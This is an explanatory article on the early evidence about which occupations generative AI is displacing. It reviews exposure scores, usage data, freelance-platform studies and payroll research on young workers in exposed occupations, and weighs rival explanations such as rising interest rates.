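# Which occupations is generative AI already displacing? The early evidence

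## How can anyone tell whether AI is displacing an occupation?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. ChatGPT, which brought it to a mass public in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and answer text. Such systems can draft letters, translate, summarise and write code, so economists expected them to affect office and professional work first. Several research groups ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Economists have since checked those rankings against contract records, payrolls and household surveys to look for displacement, the loss of paid work because AI does it instead. Freelancers in some exposed trades have lost contracts, and young workers in the most exposed occupations have fared worse than their peers in other occupations, but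 the economy as a whole shows little disruption.

Displacement is hard to observe directly. A payroll file may show that a copywriter left in May and that nobody filled the post, but not whether a chatbot now writes the copy. Researchers therefore score occupations by AI exposure, which is how much of the work AI could do or speed up, and check whether high-scoring occupations have fared worse than the rest.

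### Scoring an occupation task by task

The most influential scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 separate tasks. Human raters, and separately an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4, sorted the work under three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
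- E1, direct exposure: a person using ChatGPT alone could do the task in half the time or less, at the same quality.
- E2, exposure through further software: ChatGPT alone would not halve the time, but a tool that somebody could build on top of the model would.

The measure that most concerns employment research is β (beta). It counts an E1 task in full and an E2 task at half, because E2 tasks need extra investment before anyone saves time on them:

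β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks under each label, with tasks that O\*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, an occupation might have four core tasks, each weighted 0.2, and two supplemental tasks, each weighted 0.1. If one core and one supplemental task fall under E1, two core tasks under E2 and the rest under E0, then β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5.

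By this measure, Eloundou and colleagues put 80% of US workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed. Human raters scored survey researchers, writers, and interpreters and translators as the most exposed, while GPT-4 gave its highest scores to mathematicians, blockchain engineers and court reporters. The two top-five lists share no occupations, although the ratings agree well overall. An occupation's exact rank matters less in employment studies, which sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed.

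The raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which the authors consider a basic weakness. Some results also look odd, such as barbers being rated as fairly exposed. Other research groups have built their own scores from patents, lists of human abilities or different instructions to a model, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often led to contradictory conclusions. The β ratings also date from 2023, and *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose their validity as models improve.

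### Why a high score is not a forecast of job losses

Even a perfect β wouldn't show whether AI will raise or lower employment in an occupation, because Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to include both helping workers and replacing them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records, points out that when a task takes half the time, the effect on jobs depends largely on how much more of the product customers want once it is cheaper.

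Suppose a translation agency handles 100 documents a month, each taking one working day, and AI cuts that to half a day. If customers still send 100 documents, the agency needs only 50 days of work and has too many translators. If lower prices raise demand to 200 documents, it needs 100 days, as before. At 300 documents, it needs 150 days and has to hire. The β score is the same in all three cases. The outcome depends on how much demand rises when prices fall, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. This surely differs between products. Few people would file more tax returns if tax preparation became cheaper, but a small firm that could never afford its own software might now order some.

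A high score also does not mean that anyone has adopted the technology. Regulation may require a person to sign off the work, clients may not trust the output, or the firm may not have introduced it yet.

### Measuring what people actually do with AI

Usage scores are meant to close that last gap. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best known, the Anthropic Economic Index. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used software to match about a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the O\*NET tasks they most resembled. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in three quarters or more.

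The index also classifies how people use the model. Automating use means that AI does the task in the person's place, for example when the user hands over a document for formatting or pastes in error messages until the code runs. Complementary use means that AI helps the person do the task, for example by explaining a subject, checking a database query the user has written, or working through several drafts of a marketing plan with the user. Anthropic calls this "augmentation", but Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer "complementary" because augmentation has a different technical meaning in growth theory. Handa and colleagues classed 43% of conversations as automating and 57% as complementary.

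The split between automating and complementary use is not stable. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, and that automating use overtook complementary use. By November 2025 complementary use was ahead again, at 52% to 45%, which Anthropic (2026) suggested was partly due to changes in the product. A study that sorts occupations by one month's usage may therefore get somewhat different results with another month's data.

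Automating a task is also different from displacing a worker. An office manager who has Claude write an email is automating a task and still has a job. Users may rewrite Claude's answer after they leave the chat, and Anthropic cannot observe that. They may not even work in the occupation in question. A question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. Claude is also one of several AI products, and its users lean heavily towards programming.

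An occupation can rank very differently on exposure, which measures how much of its work AI could do, than on how much its workers use AI now. Several clerical occupations score high on exposure and low on current usage, according to a research review from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Low usage may only mean that employers have been slow to adopt AI, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do. But usage is a valuable check on whether AI has already displaced workers. If employment falls in an occupation where hardly anyone uses AI, something else is probably the cause.

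### Where lost work would show up

An employer that needs fewer copywriters can dismiss some, stop replacing those who leave, or stop giving contracts to freelancers. All three are displacement, but they leave different evidence. If four people resign from a team of 20 in a year, a hiring freeze shrinks it to 16 without any dismissals, and the people who lose out are applicants who never appear in the company's records. Falling demand for a skill can lower pay as well as the number of jobs, though lower pay isn't displacement in the strict sense because the worker still has the work.

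No single type of data covers all of this.

| Type of data | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform records | Contracts and earnings of individual freelancers, almost day by day | Employees; work that moves off the platform |
| Payroll records | Headcount, hires, separations and pay, month by month | Freelancers; whether AI was the reason |
| Household surveys | Employment and unemployment across the whole population | Changes in small groups, for lack of respondents |
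| Unemployment insurance claims | People who lost a job and applied for benefits | Applicants whom nobody hired; most freelancers |

Payroll records are the best source on the balance between hires and separations (workers leaving an employer, whether they quit or are dismissed). The largest payroll dataset in this debate, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, comes from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, enough to follow 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations separately. However, it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and it records base salary but not bonuses or share awards, where pay in many exposed occupations would be most likely to fall first.

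The official household surveys have the opposite strengths. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, represents the whole country, but dividing its respondents by age and occupation leaves groups so small that the estimates fluctuate widely. The American Community Survey (ACS) is much larger, but it is annual and its results arrive late.

Claims for unemployment insurance are timely and come closest to recording dismissals. Equitable Growth, another Washington research organisation, describes a tracker called CAIT that showed claims rising among some highly exposed groups, such as exposed workers in the technology sector. The tracker's creators caution that other economic factors could explain the rise. Claims also miss hiring freezes, which may be a more common response to AI than layoffs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026),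 people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. One AI company's customers do not represent employers in general, but their accounts are a reason not to treat a low count of layoffs as proof that AI is having no effect.

Companies may also give misleading answers when asked directly. As the Brookings review notes, it is less embarrassing for a chief executive to blame AI for a hiring freeze than to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic.

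### Comparing two groups over time

Once they have a ranking and a set of records, most researchers use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. In an invented example, employment in both exposed and less exposed jobs is indexed to 100 in November 2022. Some years later, the index is 97 for exposed jobs and 105 for less exposed jobs. Exposed jobs have lost 3 points and less exposed jobs have gained 5, so exposed jobs have fallen by 8 points relative to the others.

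Only 3 of those 8 points are lost jobs. The other 5 are jobs the exposed group would have added if it had grown as fast as the comparison group. The kept-pace shortfall expresses the whole gap as a percentage of the level the exposed group would have reached at that pace. Here the group stands at 97 instead of 105, a shortfall of about 7.6%. A headline saying "AI destroys 8% of exposed jobs" would overstate the loss and assume that AI caused it.

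The gap in growth between the exposed group and the comparison group can be attributed to AI only if both would have grown at the same rate without it, which nobody can observe. AI may also affect the comparison group. If a graduate who can't find a programming job becomes an electrician's apprentice, the exposed group has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more, so the gap widens by more than the one lost job. If AI slowed hiring equally in both groups, the method would show no effect.

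Researchers can check for a pre-trend, a divergence between the groups that began before the event under study. Suppose that in an equally long period before November 2022, the exposed jobs had already fallen 4 points relative to the others. If that decline simply continued, it accounts for half of the 8 points, and AI accounts for at most the other half. If the earlier decline had been 8 points, its continuation would account for all 8. A pre-trend can also hide an effect. If exposed jobs had been gaining 3 points on the others, the true break would be 11 points.

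A temporary boom is harder to account for than a steady decline. If exposed jobs had pulled ahead by 8 points during the pandemic and then lost 8, they would be back where they started. Researchers would then need to check whether the fall stops at the old level or continues below it.

### The trouble with late 2022

This matters because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when other changes could also have reduced hiring. The US Federal Reserve had begun to raise interest rates that March, and technology firms were pulling back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In the same year, a change in US tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of research, including software development. Programmers, who rank near the top of most exposure scores, faced all of these changes at once. The Brookings review cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that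 job postings in exposed occupations started to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and who think interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge divergent trends in their payroll data that go back to the pandemic.

November 2022 is also a doubtful starting date because, although the public could try a chatbot then, most employers took far longer to reorganise any work around one. A sudden drop in payroll employment in December 2022 would, if anything, be evidence against AI as the cause, and a slow decline over several years could have many other causes. The date is more useful for studying freelance work, because a client who tries ChatGPT one day can decide not to commission an article the next.

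## What happened to freelancers after ChatGPT and image generators appeared?

Freelance writers began to lose work within months of ChatGPT's release. The best-known evidence comes from *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, *Organization Science*, 2024). The paper covers Upwork, a large online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for short remote jobs such as editing a report or designing a logo.

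The freelance market should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment. A salaried copywriter also attends meetings, answers email and deals with clients, so a chatbot that writes good copy replaces only part of the job. A freelancer often sells only the copy. *AI's first substitution*, an article from the expense-management software company Ramp, adds that firms owe freelancers no severance and can let a contract expire.

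### How the Upwork study worked

Hui and colleagues collected the profiles and work histories of about 80,000 freelancers, each offering services in a single occupation, and followed their jobs from January 2022 to April 2023. They counted writing, editing and proofreading as the occupations most affected by ChatGPT. Writing ranks near the top of the exposure scores, and when people searched Google for "GPT" together with a type of work, that work was usually writing. They used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers in these occupations with those in less affected ones, such as data entry and administrative support.

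The researchers then repeated the comparison for an earlier event, the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney in July 2022. The affected freelancers were designers, image editors and artists. The researchers left writers out of this comparison and designers out of the first.

| Change relative to less affected occupations | Writers and editors, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after image generators |
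|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 percentage points | −1.4 percentage points |
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Monthly earnings | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Jobs per month, counting only months with work | −4.7% | −1.8% |

The second release makes coincidence less likely. Interest rates had started to rise by April 2022, but to explain the results, they would have had to hurt designers first and writers seven months later, each time relative to other freelancers. Before each release, trends were similar for affected and less affected freelancers, and the gap between them then widened month by month.

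Press reports on the 2023 draft said that writers had lost 4.7% of their jobs, while later accounts say 2%. Hui and colleagues had already given both estimates in the draft, and the 4.7% applies only to months in which a freelancer found work. The journal version moved the results for designers from an appendix into the main analysis and used finer measures of freelancers' quality.

Even so, 2% is probably too low. The researchers measured jobs on a scale that resembles a logarithm but allows zeros, and changes on it approximate percentages only when the numbers are large. Freelancers start an average of 0.35 jobs a month, and in most months they start none. Going from one job to none is a loss of 100%, but it moves the scale by only 0.88. Other estimates point to a bigger loss. The researchers equate the 1.2-point fall in the chance of any work with a drop of about 10%. If those who still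 found work had 4.7% fewer jobs, writers lost about 14% of their jobs. A Poisson model, a standard method for counts with many zeros, also gives about 14% in the paper's appendix. For designers it gives about 5%, but the margin of error is too wide to tell us much.

The earnings figure has the same problem and is less robust. Without adjustments for each freelancer's track record, the estimated fall in writers' earnings is 3.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

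### Did a strong record protect anyone?

Hui and colleagues found that more skilled freelancers did not reliably have smaller losses, although economists usually expect skilled workers to cope better with new technology. The study used six measures of skill, including past earnings, client ratings and hourly rates. Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost a further 2.4% of jobs and 8.7% of earnings, on the study's scale, compared with other writers. Among designers the badge made no clear difference, but those with higher past earnings lost more.

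The researchers suggest three possible reasons why top freelancers may have lost more than others. Top freelancers may do kinds of work that AI replaces more easily. Weaker freelancers may have adopted AI more readily and improved their work. Or top freelancers may have suffered because they charged more and did not cut their prices when AI offered a cheaper substitute. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they did not know who used AI, and they call the evidence that top freelancers lost more "suggestive". Another possibility is that people who rarely find work have little to lose.

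The researchers' later Brookings article for a general audience, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, puts more weight on the second reason. If a cheap freelancer with ChatGPT can produce nearly the same copy as an expensive one, clients have less reason to pay for a reputation.

Newer data fit that account. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this advantage shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by about 10% more in the last four quarters. In those quarters, work in exposed categories also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang did not observe AI use either, but if clients had come to see freelancers as interchangeable, one would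 expect them to choose cheaper ones.

### Which kinds of work clients stopped posting

A freelancer may have fewer jobs because clients want less work done or because more freelancers are competing for it. Two other teams measured demand directly by counting the jobs that clients posted.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared freelance job posts for writing and coding, which it classed as prone to automation, with posts for work that needs more manual effort. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, and writing posts fell the most. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21% relative to the manual group. Posts for image work fell by 17% after the image generators came out.

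The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone got a raise. If clients stop posting simple $50 jobs and keep posting difficult $500 ones, average pay rises even though there is less work.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the market more finely, sorting more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for. They classed 12 clusters as replaceable by language models, 59 as complementary to them and 45 as unaffected, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o that they checked and sometimes overruled.

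Posts in the replaceable clusters fell by 7%, but demand in the unaffected clusters was growing, so the relative decline was 25%. Posts would have grown by roughly 24% if they had kept pace, so about three quarters of the shortfall was missed growth. The decline was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. Writing "About Us" pages for websites fell by 59% and translation between Western European languages by 23%.

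The complementary clusters showed no significant change as a group, but there were large differences within it. Demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Posts seeking novices declined in the complementary clusters, so a copywriter who has lost clients can't easily move into the growing part of the market, where clients increasingly want specialists. This decline is consistent with the finding about top-rated writers, which concerns different kinds of work.

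The two studies also seem to disagree about programming, which Demirci and colleagues found was shrinking. But they put coding in one broad group, which could hide growing demand for chatbots alongside falling demand for simple scripts.

### Did the losses last?

All three studies stop in 2023, when many clients were still trying out the technology. Later evidence suggests the losses grew. Siddiq and Zhang estimate that contracts in the most exposed category, translation, fell by 7.0% relative to an unexposed category over the whole period after ChatGPT, and by 9.6% in the four quarters to March 2026. The scale they use understates percentage losses when many values are zero, and more than half of theirs are. Their data also leave out anyone who closed an account before March 2026, including freelancers who gave up entirely.

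*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, reports a similar pattern for writers. Job posts for content writing, such as blog articles and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Content writing's share of posts then fell from about 1.8% in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later.

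Designers have held up better on this measure. Over the same year, graphic and presentation design stayed at more than a tenth of all posts, art and illustration lost a little of its small share, and the share for video and animation grew. Because these are shares of the total, they do not show whether designers have as much work as before 2022. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 10 of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI, and 7 of the 11 said it was replacing work. One said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most.

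Translators' losses are harder to attribute to ChatGPT because machine translation is much older. Hui and colleagues cite work by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, who found that Google's translation software had already reduced translators' employment. Some of the recent decline may be a continuation of that earlier one.

Chin and colleagues also checked whether the categories that people use ChatGPT for most, relative to their size on Upwork, were the ones that lost share. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted this pattern. Of the other 20, six gained share despite relatively high ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite relatively low use. So usage alone is a rather weak guide to which freelancers will lose work.

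### Following the clients' money

None of these studies shows whether the clients who hire fewer freelancers are the ones paying for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines this question using spending records from Ramp, Stevens's employer. The share of the firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

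Stevens then compared the firms that had relied most on freelancers with those that had relied least. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens concludes that each dollar cut from freelance work was accompanied by only $0.03 of extra AI spending. Dividing the two estimates gives about $0.05, however, and the figure for firms that relied moderately on freelancers is $0.30.

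This doesn't measure the price of having AI do a freelancer's job, because a firm may buy AI for its own software product and drop its freelancers for unrelated reasons. The sample also exaggerates the decline. Stevens selected firms that were paying freelancers in early 2022, and some of them must have been in the middle of a one-off project, so many would have spent less three years later even without ChatGPT. The heaviest users' freelance spending had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022, which Stevens acknowledges as a possible pre-trend. The study shows that firms moved money from freelancers to AI, but not how much of that shift AI caused.

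### From freelancers to employees

A contract may disappear from Upwork because the client started paying a trusted freelancer directly, which would look the same in Upwork's and Ramp's records as a client replacing the freelancer with AI. Hui and colleagues think this leakage is small, citing earlier research that found few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other.

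Perhaps more often, clients now do the work themselves. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, against 1.3% of Upwork posts. That is displacement, although the two datasets aren't linked and nobody knows how many of those users would otherwise have hired a writer. Sometimes an employee will do the work instead. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI makes junior staff more productive, so firms need fewer novice freelancers. If so, freelancers' losses would reflect work moving to employees, and it would be a mistake to predict similar losses among employees from them.

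Platform studies can also miss new work, especially when they track people by their old occupation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some freelancers adapted by offering services that complement AI. On Upwork, fixed-price projects that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than comparable projects that don't, according to Chin and colleagues. Hourly rates differ by only about 1.5%, so the budgets are higher mainly because the projects are bigger.

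The main reason to treat freelancers as an early sign is that clients can cut their work quickly. If employers want less writing but are slow to reorganise jobs, salaried writers should see the same losses a few years later, probably through reduced hiring. But freelance work is unusual because it comes in separate pieces with a clear brief, which makes it both quick to cut and easier for a chatbot to take over. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to jobs that combine many tasks.

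The clearest difference so far between freelancers and employees is in how experience affects their losses. Top freelancers lost at least as much as the rest, whereas experienced employees in exposed occupations show no comparable loss. One plausible reason is that an employee's experience includes knowledge of the firm, its customers and its past mistakes, which a client buying a single article from a stranger doesn't pay for.

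## Are young workers losing ground in the most exposed occupations?

In the largest payroll dataset on this question, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, while employment of people the same age in other occupations has grown. The evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised heavily in August 2026.

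### How the payroll study works

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a balanced panel, which includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise, a large bank that switched to ADP would look like a hiring boom. But the panel leaves out new firms and firms that closed, and surviving firms tend to grow faster. Employment in the panel rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 3.1% in the official national count. The researchers also use a smaller panel that goes back to January 2018 to check for trends that began before generative AI spread.

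The study counts full-time workers in six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and sorts their occupations into exposure quintiles by β score. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists. The least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers, warehouse labourers and home health aides. Each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, but not necessarily a fifth of the workers. In the sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online dashboard, which updates the results monthly, the most exposed quintile held 38% of workers in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6%.

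About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled the gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records where they could. With the gaps filled, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its November 2022 level, compared with 8% below without any filling.

### Where the 19% comes from

Across all ages, employment grew slightly less in the most exposed quintile than in the whole sample between November 2022 and June 2026, by about 4% compared with about 6%.

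Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is the resulting shortfall: employment in the exposed group is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Only about half of the 21-point gap between the groups comes from a fall in employment in the exposed occupations. The rest comes from growth in the less exposed ones.

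Older workers show no comparable gap. In the same two quintiles, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth quintile than in the least exposed one and 15 points lower in the fourth, but about the same in the second and third. For workers aged 26 to 30, growth in the fifth quintile was 5 points lower than in the least exposed one, which could be chance, and for those aged 35 to 40 there was no difference.

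In November 2022, 57% of the young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed quintiles. Growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline in those quintiles, so total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. Young women's employment in the most exposed quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for young men, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed occupations, so the difference isn't specific to AI exposure.

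### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The 13%, 16% and 19% that news reports have cited from successive versions of the study come from two different measures, so they don't form a single trend. The 13% (August 2025) and the 16% (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025) are regression estimates that compare the most and least exposed quintiles within the same firm in the same month. If a bank cuts all hiring by a fifth because interest rates have risen, the regression removes that cut and keeps only the difference between the bank's exposed and less exposed staff. The 19% is the simple shortfall worked out above, with no adjustment for firms.

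| Data up to | Regression with firm controls, fifth quintile against first | Kept-pace shortfall, top two quintiles against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% as published | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% as published | not given |
| June 2026 | about 5%, not statistically distinguishable from zero | 19% |

The shortfall has grown, but the regression estimate has shrunk. The August 2026 revision matches job titles to exposure scores more accurately and fills in missing occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the firm-level estimates are sensitive to these changes. With looser rules about which firms to include, the estimate for the fifth quintile is about 7% and statistically significant. The estimate for the fourth quintile, at 11% to 12%, has held up better. If AI is the cause, it is odd that the second most exposed group now shows the larger and more robust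 decline.

The two older headline figures, 13% and 16%, also seem slightly too high. The regressions measure changes in logarithms, and the published estimates of 11.7 and 15 log points correspond to declines of about 11% and 14%. The headline figures are closer to the percentage by which the less exposed group exceeded the exposed one.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. Hiring rates have fallen too, and for young workers they have fallen further in the most exposed occupations. The gap has therefore opened mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people, although a drop in quits could have offset some extra dismissals.

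A hiring slowdown hurts the young even without AI. Many 22-to-25-year-olds leave the age group every year by turning 26, and only new hires can replace them. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which newcomers suffer first because they depend on vacancies. Exposed occupations may be especially vulnerable because more of them require a degree, so they recruit more of their staff at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap between exposed and less exposed occupations appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where the two groups recruit at more similar ages.

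Pay has moved much less than employment. Average base pay followed similar trends across age groups and exposure quintiles. Averages can mislead when hiring falls, because the remaining staff are more senior and better paid, so the researchers also looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with one firm. Young recruits' pay showed no clear relation to exposure. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Employers rarely cut salaries, which may be why they have adjusted hiring instead.

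### What kind of AI use goes with the decline

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by how people use Claude for their tasks. They estimated the effects of automating use, complementary use and total use together, so each result holds the other two constant. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 points less. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to 1 for workers over 35. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49. Usage data from September 2025 to April 2026 give a similar result, with a gap of 8 points instead of 10 for the youngest group.

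The researchers consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be having an effect. It isn't obvious why higher interest rates or a bad year for graduates would affect occupations differently depending on how people use a chatbot. But the usage categories are crude. General maintenance and repair workers rank among the occupations with the most complementary use, presumably because of a few conversations. The results are similar, though, without the occupations that Claude users rarely ask about. Work that people can hand over entirely to a chatbot may also be work that firms could already send abroad or automate with older software, and this regression doesn't adjust for that.

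State data show a similar pattern. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, more than in states with less use. But states also differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects young workers more because it replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, better than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A language model can state the depreciation rules that a new accountant has learned, but an experienced accountant also knows which client tends to report bad news late. To test the idea, the researchers had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations heavy in codified knowledge,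 and older workers' employment grew faster in those heavy in tacit knowledge. Only the result for older workers holds after adjusting for how many people in the occupation have degrees.

### Programmers and customer service staff

Software developers are the best-known case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by September 2025, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak. The dashboard's October 2026 update still showed a large decline for this group, smaller declines for the next age groups, and growth among older developers. Customer service representatives show a similar pattern, with declines up to age 30 and growth above it. Among home health aides, whose work is barely exposed to AI, the youngest group has grown fastest.

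Across all ages, the number of programmers is still growing, but more slowly. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the Current Population Survey to track occupations that rely heavily on programming, which employ about 3.7% of US workers. They found that employment in these occupations has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release.

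Part of a slowdown like this could come from weakness in the industries that employ programmers. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how programmer employment would have changed if programmers had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. Weakness in those industries explained some of the slowdown, but a substantial part remained, which means employers were also changing the mix of people they hired. AI could explain that change, but so could firms in many industries having hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Crane and Soto add that people in other occupations may now write code with AI's help, and that programmers may find good jobs elsewhere, so people trained as programmers may be harmed less than the slowdown suggests.

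Programming accounts for little of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap narrowed only from 19.3 to 19.0 points in the panel that starts in 2021. Removing technology firms reduced it to 16.6 points. The end of the technology boom and the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software research can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

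### Could something other than AI explain it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. They tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are similar in another respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. The table gives the results for the panel that starts in 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Young workers' employment growth, fifth quintile minus first | Distinguishable from zero? |
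|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | Yes |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 points | Yes |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | Barely |
| All three | −8.0 points | No |

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom. That reversal was complete by about November 2022. If nothing else had been going on, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for another 17 points.

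However, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The decline was 13 points in the two and a half years before the launch and 17 points in the three and a half years after it, or about 5 points a year in both periods. The case that AI caused the later decline therefore depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would otherwise have stopped.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found other signs that the decline started early. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that a worker in a given occupation group and state would be claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, that risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when damage from AI should have been growing. These records cover workers of all ages in 22 broad groups and miss graduates who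 have never had a job, so they are a poor test of a decline in entry-level hiring. To study graduates, Frank and colleagues used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months before ChatGPT's launch.

This is good evidence that the trouble began without ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about why it has continued. The job histories end in December 2024 and the benefit records in October 2025, while young workers' employment in the ADP sample kept falling further behind. In July 2025 it was 15% lower than if it had kept pace, and by June 2026 it was 19% lower.

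**Interest rates.** Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, favour rising interest rates as the explanation and argue that the decline came too fast for AI to be the main cause. Almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Rates rose by more than 5 percentage points from March 2022 to the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Frank and colleagues' benefit records support this explanation. Once the analysis allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's launch explains almost nothing more.

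Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates affect employment overall, but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure, and controlling for that sensitivity barely changes the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity is weak because it uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect goods production, so it may not capture what happened to office work in 2022.

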